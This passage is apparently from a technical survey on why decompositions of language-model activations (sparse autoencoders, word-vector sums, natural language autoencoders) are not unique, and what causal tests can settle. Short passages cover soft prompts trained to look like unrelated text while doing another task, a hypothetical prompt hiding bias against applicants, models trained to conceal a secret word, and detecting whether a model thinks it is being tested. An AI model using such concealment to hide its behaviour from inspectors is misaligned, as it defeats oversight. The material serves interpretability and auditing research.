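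They make three changes to the TopK design. The first allows negative weights, so a vector no longer needs a separate vector for its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes vectors used together towards right angles to each other. This penalty is based on restricted isometry but covers only combinations likely to occur in the data. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises the vectors' weights five times.

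Nelson and colleagues tested each version on artificial data made from 4,096 known random vectors in 768 dimensions. They also tested each version on activations of Pythia-160M, using an SAE of the same size with 40 active features. In the table, "cosine" is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary vectors from two runs. "Overlap" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

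| Version (each adds to the one above) | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the complete design is nearly perfect. On Pythia, an overlap of 0.40 means two TopK runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active features. Allowing negative weights raises this to about 31. The five-step encoder then lowers it to about 22, although this version has the smallest error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find its best solution.

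### Agreement between runs and true features

If two training runs produce incompatible accounts of how a model works, at least one account is wrong. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement. But two runs can produce the same wrong account, because they use the same loss, which may favour the wrong features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An SAE with six vectors needs two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine vectors can learn one for each combination of colour and shape and use only one for the blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Every run might learn the same nine vectors, none of which would be one of the network's six features.

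With artificial data, researchers can test directly whether an SAE recovers the true vectors, because those vectors are known. In a language model they are unknown, so researchers can only compare SAEs with one another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference, but only 2% of features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs have found the same features, and a feature that matches the reference isn't necessarily a true one.

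Checking whether features are stable does reveal some errors that readable labels don't. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, but a much smaller share of the features was stable.

### How dictionary size changes the decomposition

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). They compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. As the SAEs grew, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

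To find out what the extra features contribute, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, because they added information it lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", and the nearest vectors in the 768-feature SAE had cosines of only about 0.3 to it. Features with a close counterpart usually increased the error, because the sum then counted the same content twice. Replacing the counterparts with these features worked better than adding them.

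The vectors of larger SAEs weren't atomic either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 vectors, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large SAE. It decomposed the vector for Albert Einstein into vectors for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

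On average, the second SAE used about four vectors per feature and explained 55% of the variance, so these sums leave out much of the original vectors. The sums are also sparse decompositions, so the same vectors can be decomposed in other ways. A readable sum for "Einstein" doesn't establish that the model builds the concept from those parts.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a true dictionary. They assume that such a dictionary exists, that the weights can be recovered from sums of its vectors, and that every combination of K features occurs with freely varying weights. They prove that, under these assumptions, no comparable exact dictionary can use fewer terms per input, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

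The nine colour–shape vectors, which seem to contradict this by using one term instead of two, work only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If the strengths of the colour and the shape varied independently, no single "blue square" vector could reproduce both. Whether large SAEs tend to find atoms or compounds therefore depends on how independently a model's features vary.

Concepts in a hierarchy vary less freely, because every text about dogs is also about animals. If *animal* is active whenever *dog* is, then for any number λ

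x₁ *animal* + x₂ *dog* = (x₁ + λx₂) *animal* + x₂ (*dog* − λ *animal*).

Both sides have two terms, and as long as λ isn't negative, both features are active on the same texts as before. So the vector for *dog* is not unique, even if the set of texts that activate it is unique.

Peng and colleagues predict that larger SAEs keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts, using two text embedding models. About 70% of the vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of vectors matched.

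This is compatible with the low overlap between seeds. About 3,000 of the 4,096 vectors persisted, but they make up only 2% of the largest dictionary, and common features were more likely to persist. The comparison does not show how many of the rarer vectors in the rest of that dictionary would be learned again with a different seed.

Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and came back in larger SAEs. One responded to text starting with the letter *a*, which medium SAEs covered with separate features for "ab", "ap" and so on. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, this no longer happened. Feature splitting may come partly from too tight a limit on the number of active features, not just from size.

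### A learned dictionary for SONAR

Pochinkov and Darmawan trained an SAE on the sentence embeddings of SONAR, the model whose decoder turns vectors back into text. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 medium's token vectors, so the SAE's dictionary is easy to compare with a dictionary of those token vectors.

| | GPT-2 medium's vocabulary | SONAR's SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 50,257 | 131,072 |
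| Vectors per dimension | 49 | 128 |
| Smallest possible null space | 49,233 dimensions | 130,048 dimensions |
| Source of the vectors | The model's own table | Training on about 1.2 billion tokens |
| Labels | Fixed in advance | Added after training |

The SAE uses 64 vectors per embedding. If its vectors are in general position, the limit for uniqueness is again 512, so when 64 of them sum exactly to an embedding, no other sum of 64 or fewer does. But for a dictionary of this shape, pairwise cosines could guarantee uniqueness only up to 16 terms, and the bound for random dictionaries gives 61. The SAE's sums are also only approximate, so even the limit of 512 doesn't rule out other lists of vectors with a similar error.

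A vocabulary makes a description easy to read, but it lacks separate vectors for the senses of *bank* and for phrases like "prompt injection". A learned dictionary can have a vector for each meaning or phrase that occurs often enough in the data. It can also use one vector for things that a reader would separate. Peng and colleagues found a feature in an SAE with 4,096 features that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. A larger SAE, with 131,072 features, had separate vectors for these.

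The vectors of a learned dictionary are numbered rather than named, so someone has to find out what each one represents. Usually a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and researchers test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Pochinkov and Darmawan publish their automatic descriptions separately from the SAE. A description can be wrong even if the decomposition is right, a problem that tokens don't have in the same way because their spelling is known.

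Researchers also label a feature by the tokens that its vector makes more likely to come next. This method applies the logit lens to the learned vector, so the labels are limited to the model's vocabulary, a restriction that the learned dictionary was meant to avoid.

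## What would make one decomposition the correct one

Suppose one analyst describes the embedding (4, 4) as "ocean, winter" and another describes it as "ship, ice". A short argument suggests that nothing the model does with the embedding can settle their disagreement:

1. Both decompositions are exact, so they add up to the same vector.
2. The later layers receive only that vector.
3. Layers that receive the same vector compute the same result.

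The later layers' computations cannot depend on which decomposition an analyst writes down. The forum post *Standard SAEs might be incoherent* calls the same difficulty for learned dictionaries a "choosing problem", because many lists of feature weights decode to the same vector.

### How far the argument reaches

Most decompositions in practice are approximate, so two of them can have different sums. An experimenter can then replace the activation with each sum and check which one better preserves the model's output. For example, the best one-word approximations of (4, 4) are (4.8, 1.6), from *ocean*, and (1.6, 4.8), from *winter*. A later layer that subtracts the second coordinate from the first would get 3.2 with *ocean* and −3.2 with *winter*, instead of 0. But this experiment cannot distinguish two lists with the same sum. Without the intervention, the model receives the full activation,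 including whatever the analyst's sum leaves out, so the argument applies unchanged.

The second premise can fail for a language model, because the model keeps a separate activation at every position of the text and later layers can use activations from earlier positions. If the text contained *ocean* and *winter*, the activations at those positions may still represent the two words separately, even if the last position holds only their sum. The model could then respond differently to a text with *ship* and *ice*, but the difference would come from the other positions, not from the vector (4, 4). The premise holds if the analyst decomposes the activations at all positions together. It also holds for SONAR, whose decoder works from a single embedding.

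A network could also pass on the coefficients. If one layer computed the list (0, 0, 1, 1) and sent it to the next layer instead of the weighted sum of token vectors, the decomposition into "ship" and "ice" would be a fact about the network. A sparse autoencoder computes such a list, but analysts usually train it separately from the language model, which never uses the list.

The third premise holds for a fixed model. A model that picks its words at random can write different texts from the same vector, but the probabilities of those texts stay the same.

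The argument leaves open whether one decomposition could be correct because of how the vector arose, or because of how the later layers respond to other vectors. Suppose a later neuron computes (3e₁ − e₂)/8 from the coordinates of the embedding. For any sum of *ocean* and *winter*, this equals the weight of *ocean*. A neuron that computed e₁/4 would give the weight of *ship* in any sum of *ship* and *ice*. Both neurons compute 1 from (4, 4), but from (3, 1) the first computes 1 and the second 0.75. The model's responses to many embeddings can therefore favour one set of words, even though its response to a single embedding can't.

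### Four standards of correctness

One could call a decomposition correct if it consists of the tokens that produced the vector. This standard works when we know how the vector was made. Researchers who recover a bag of words from a sum of word vectors can check the result against the text. But the standard doesn't apply to a vector that wasn't made by adding token vectors. When a model infers *spider* from a description of a web, it computes an activation through many layers, and *spider* is not one of the input tokens.

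The brevity standard selects the shortest list within a given error. An exhaustive search or a proof based on the spark can establish that a list is the shortest. The standard can fail when lists tie, as with the six pairs of words that give (4, 4) exactly. It also depends on the vocabulary. If someone added the word *iceberg* with the vector (4, 4), "iceberg" would become the correct description, even though the rest of the model was unchanged.

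If decompositions are judged by use, the correct one lists the directions that later parts of the model respond to. Interventions can provide evidence of which directions those are, as the J-space swaps in Claude do. This standard can't distinguish between decompositions if everything after the activation is linear. When the same activation is written as a sum of *ocean* and *winter* and as a sum of *ship* and *ice*, the weight of *ocean* equals 1.5 times the weight of *ship* minus 0.5 times the weight of *ice*, so a linear computation on one pair of weights is also a linear computation on the other. A threshold on a weight, such as 0.6, can distinguish them. Even then, the direction that the model uses may not correspond to any word.

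The standard of agreement requires different methods, training runs or dictionaries to produce the same list. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the right answer, for example by comparing sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds. But methods can agree because they share a bias. Orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimization both decomposed the sum of a and b into 1.25c + 0.25b, which is wrong by the standard of origin.

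### The vector for "queen"

In a famous example from 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for *man* from the vector for *king*, added the vector for *woman*, and found that the result was close to the vector for *queen*. The vector for *queen* therefore has two descriptions that both seem informative.

If GPT-2 medium's token vectors are in general position, their spark (the size of the smallest linearly dependent subset) is 1,025. Any exact decomposition of a token's vector, other than the token itself, then needs at least 1,024 tokens. "King − man + woman" has only three, so it can't exactly equal the vector for "queen".

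The accuracy of the approximation depends on what *king* and *queen* don't share. Suppose *man*, *woman* and a direction for royalty are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose also that *king* is *man* plus royalty plus a part of its own, and *queen* is *woman* plus royalty plus a part of its own, with these two parts perpendicular to each other and to the other three vectors. The result of the analogy is then *woman* plus royalty plus *king*'s own part.

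| Length of each word's own part | Cosine of the result with *queen* | Cosine of the result with *king* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Analogy tests usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers, so *queen* could count as correct in the last row although the result is much closer to *king*. Even in the first row, the squared length of the difference between the result and *queen* is 22% of the squared length of *queen*.

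The evidence on real vectors is consistent with a useful but loose relation. Templeton's original fastText vectors gave the right word for 88% of analogies, but this figure doesn't measure how near the right word was. With whole sentences in SONAR, the corresponding analogy produced "A kingwoman is a male monarch".

The four standards don't all favour the same description of the vector in the model's input table:

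| Standard | Favoured description | What could favour "king − man + woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | *Queen*, because the model looks up that token | An activation that the model computed from a text about a king and a woman |
| Brevity | *Queen*, with one token and no error | Removing *queen* from the dictionary |
| Use | Open until someone tests it | Later layers that respond to royalty and gender separately |
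| Agreement | *Queen*, which OMP and exact L1 minimization both return if all token vectors have length 1 | Methods that agree on it after the removal of *queen* |

Methods that forbid negative weights cannot return "king − man + woman", however the model uses the vector, so if they all return *queen*, that is not evidence against the longer description.

To test whether the model uses a decomposition, an experimenter could replace the vector for *queen* with the result of the analogy and compare the model's answers. If the later layers depend only on royalty and gender, the model should still choose the right pronoun and title. Questions about the chess piece would be a harder test, because the relevant information may be in the part of the vector specific to *queen*.

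### What a causal test can separate

Removing one term from a decomposition changes the vector. If the model's output then changes, the direction of that term matters, at least for this activation. A rival decomposition may name another direction that passes the same test. The neuron that computes (3e₁ − e₂)/8 and switches on above 0.6 is an example:

| Change to (4, 4) | New vector | Result | Neuron |
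|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | 1 | On |
| Remove *ocean* | (1, 3) | 0 | Off |
| Remove *winter* | (3, 1) | 1 | On |
| Remove *ship* | (0, 4) | −0.5 | Off |
| Remove *ice* | (4, 0) | 1.5 | On |
| Add a second *winter* | (5, 7) | 1 | On |
| Add a second *ice* | (4, 8) | 0.5 | Off |

An analyst who removed only *ocean* and *winter* would conclude that the neuron depends on *ocean* and ignores *winter*, while another who removed only *ship* and *ice* would have equally good evidence that it depends on *ship* and ignores *ice*. Adding a second *winter* has no effect, which is consistent with the first conclusion, but adding a second *ice* switches the neuron off, which contradicts the second.

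An experiment on a real model could follow the same plan. For each of many activations, the experimenter would find two lists with different words and about the same reconstruction error. Each list would imply predictions about which outputs should change, and which should not, when one of its words is changed. Where words from the two lists have similar vectors, the experimenter would change only the part of each vector that is perpendicular to the other, because a change along the shared part tests both words at once. The changes would have equal length, and random directions equally similar to the original words would serve as a control. If one list's predictions were more accurate in new contexts, that would be evidence that its words are closer to the directions the model uses. If both were equally accurate, the experimenter could not choose between them by the standard of use.

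The J-space experiments came close to this design, but they compared a sparse sum with its remainder. To choose between two lists, an experimenter would have to compare two sums, or two sets of terms with the same sum.

Successful interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate "dormant pathways", which play no part in the model's normal behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the dispute about this.

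Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for *ocean* and −1 for *ship*, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate affects the output but is normally 0. If we replace the component of *ocean*'s activation (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of *ship*'s activation (−1, 0), we get (0, −1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, so the diagonal direction passes the causal test even though the model never used it to tell the two words apart. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found in this way can still help predict and control the model.

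### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual causal criteria leave only one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to name the logic gates the network used and the neurons that implemented them.

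They first searched for parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. For each part, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part, or about 45,500 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that match each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if exchanging a step's value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as exchanging the matching activity in the network. This causal test is stricter than removing one term because it covers every possible exchange. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

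As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation from the first search. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

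The counts show that more than one explanation of the same network can pass a demanding causal test. They don't show that a particular activation in a language model has rival word lists that pass the same tests, because these networks are tiny and the explanations are circuits of logic gates, not sums of token vectors. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

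### Prompts that read as unrelated text

The words nearest to a vector can be a very poor description of its effect. This can happen with continuous prompts, also called soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors put before each input to a language model. Researchers train these vectors to adapt the model to a task while leaving the model itself unchanged. The vectors have the same number of coordinates as token vectors, so each one can be translated into the token with the highest dot product, but that token may not reflect what the vector does.

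In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained such prompts to do one task while reading as a text about something else. They added a training penalty that kept the vectors close to those of a chosen text. They tested GPT-2 large on five classification tasks with 62 unrelated texts, some of which were instructions for other tasks. For four of the five tasks, the translated prompts had an average word overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy was on average less than 2% below that of unrestricted prompts. For the fifth, the overlap was 86% and the drop was 2.3%.

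One prompt for sorting news articles by topic read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts, yet with it the model classified 89.2% of the articles correctly. Prompts required to describe their task accurately did no better on average than prompts required to read as unrelated text.

Every token is the best match for infinitely many vectors, which fill a region of the space, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within that region. If a learned prompt vector is the chosen token's vector plus a small remainder, and the token has nothing to do with the task, the prompt must work because of the remainder. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the remainder is unimportant.

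The result depends on deliberate training, so it doesn't show that ordinary activations are this misleading. With only four vectors, the researchers also struggled to match the chosen text without losing accuracy. But the prompts are a clear case in which the text a prompt came from doesn't describe what the prompt does. Training started from the vectors of the unrelated text, so that text is the better candidate for the prompt's origin.

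Later methods describe the task a prompt performs instead of translating its vectors one by one. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) inserted the activations that a prompt produces into another run of the same model, which then wrote a description of the task. For a prompt that sorts news, the model wrote "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". The descriptions were usually more accurate for prompts that performed better. They also helped find faults, because when a description contained words linked to a known bias in the training data, the model's predictions tended to show that bias.

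An accurate description can still leave out much of what a prompt does. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate continuous prompts into text, then used the text as a prompt. On average, the text kept 32% of the original prompt's performance. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes a general measure of this kind, which compares a language model's outputs under the continuous prompt with its outputs under the corresponding text. Several texts could score equally well, so a good score can show that a description is adequate but not that it is unique.

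### Replacing the sum with a written description

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, describe an activation in sentences. They consist of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes an explanation, and the reconstructor receives only the explanation and computes an activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both to minimize

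‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the explanation and AR is the reconstructor. In the sum Dx, the vectors in D determine what each word contributes. Here, a trained network determines what a whole text contributes. Sentences can also express relations that a list of words can't, such as who did what to whom.

Several descriptions can reconstruct one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, and paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Because these changes keep the meaning, the result suggests that the verbalizer does not rely on a hidden code of word choices.

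The number of possible texts leaves a lot of room for other descriptions. Suppose activations have 1,024 coordinates, all of which vary independently and equally according to a normal distribution. Shannon's theory of lossy compression then requires

(1,024 / 2) × log₂(1 / 0.3) ≈ 889 bits

to account for 70% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit explanations to under 500 tokens, and 500 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry about 7,800 bits. There are far more texts than the reconstructor needs to tell apart, although most of them are gibberish.

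Descriptions with different meanings can also reconstruct activations nearly as well as each other. The verbalizer first learns from examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed these guesses for an autoencoder based on Qwen2.5-7B. When the guesses were entirely implausible, 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's statements were implausible too, but it reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that started with plausible guesses. Autoencoders that learned from the same kind of guesses could therefore agree because of the guesses rather than the activations.

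Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation even if it describes the activation wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without summarizing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example by Chalnev, whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers were still better than the explanations at recognizing properties of the same activations.

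Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims about the original text from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. This is some evidence that truth matters to the reconstruction, but the difference was noisy, and false claims remained common throughout training. The explanations were more reliable on general themes than on details. For example, an explanation might correctly identify Korean historical records as the topic but name a source that the text never mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a reconstructor's response to a changed claim can differ from the target model's, so it also scores explanations with a reconstructor that was not trained together with the verbalizer.

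Causal tests provide separate evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of an activation from a moment when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to replace the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse, computed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model choose more odd numbers, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The edited concepts therefore had some influence on the model. As with sparse sums, though, a different pair of texts whose activations had the same difference would have had the same effect.

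*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models separately trained to conceal a secret word, describing how each model's activations differed from those of its original version. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word. Because the secret word is known, this test is better evidence than reconstruction alone, but it checks only that word and not the rest of the description.

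### When a unique answer is unnecessary

One reply is that a decomposition doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two decompositions give the same answers to every question an analyst will ask, the analyst can use whichever is more convenient.

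This is enough when the description only has to suggest something to check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Natural language explanations of the model's activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. The examples confirmed the suspicion, so it didn't matter whether another description would have been as good.

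It can also be enough for comparing situations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often explanations mentioned that the model was being tested. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test. A measure that moves in the right direction can show which of two tests is more realistic. They caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

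To steer a model, an analyst needs a direction that reliably has the desired effect and few others. Two directions may do this equally well in the situations tested but have different effects elsewhere, as removing *ocean* and removing *ship* did. Predictive success in those tests therefore justifies using either direction only in similar situations.

Prediction alone cannot establish that something is absent. If one list for an activation contains no word related to deception, another list with the same error may contain one. An auditor would have to examine the other lists, or test for deception directly, before concluding anything from the missing word. Prediction alone also cannot establish why a model acted as it did, because descriptions that imply different reasons can predict the same action.

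The risk is greatest when someone has a stake in what the description says. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt describe a harmless task, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group. A customer who tests it on a few applicants might find that the description predicts every result because none of them belong to that group.
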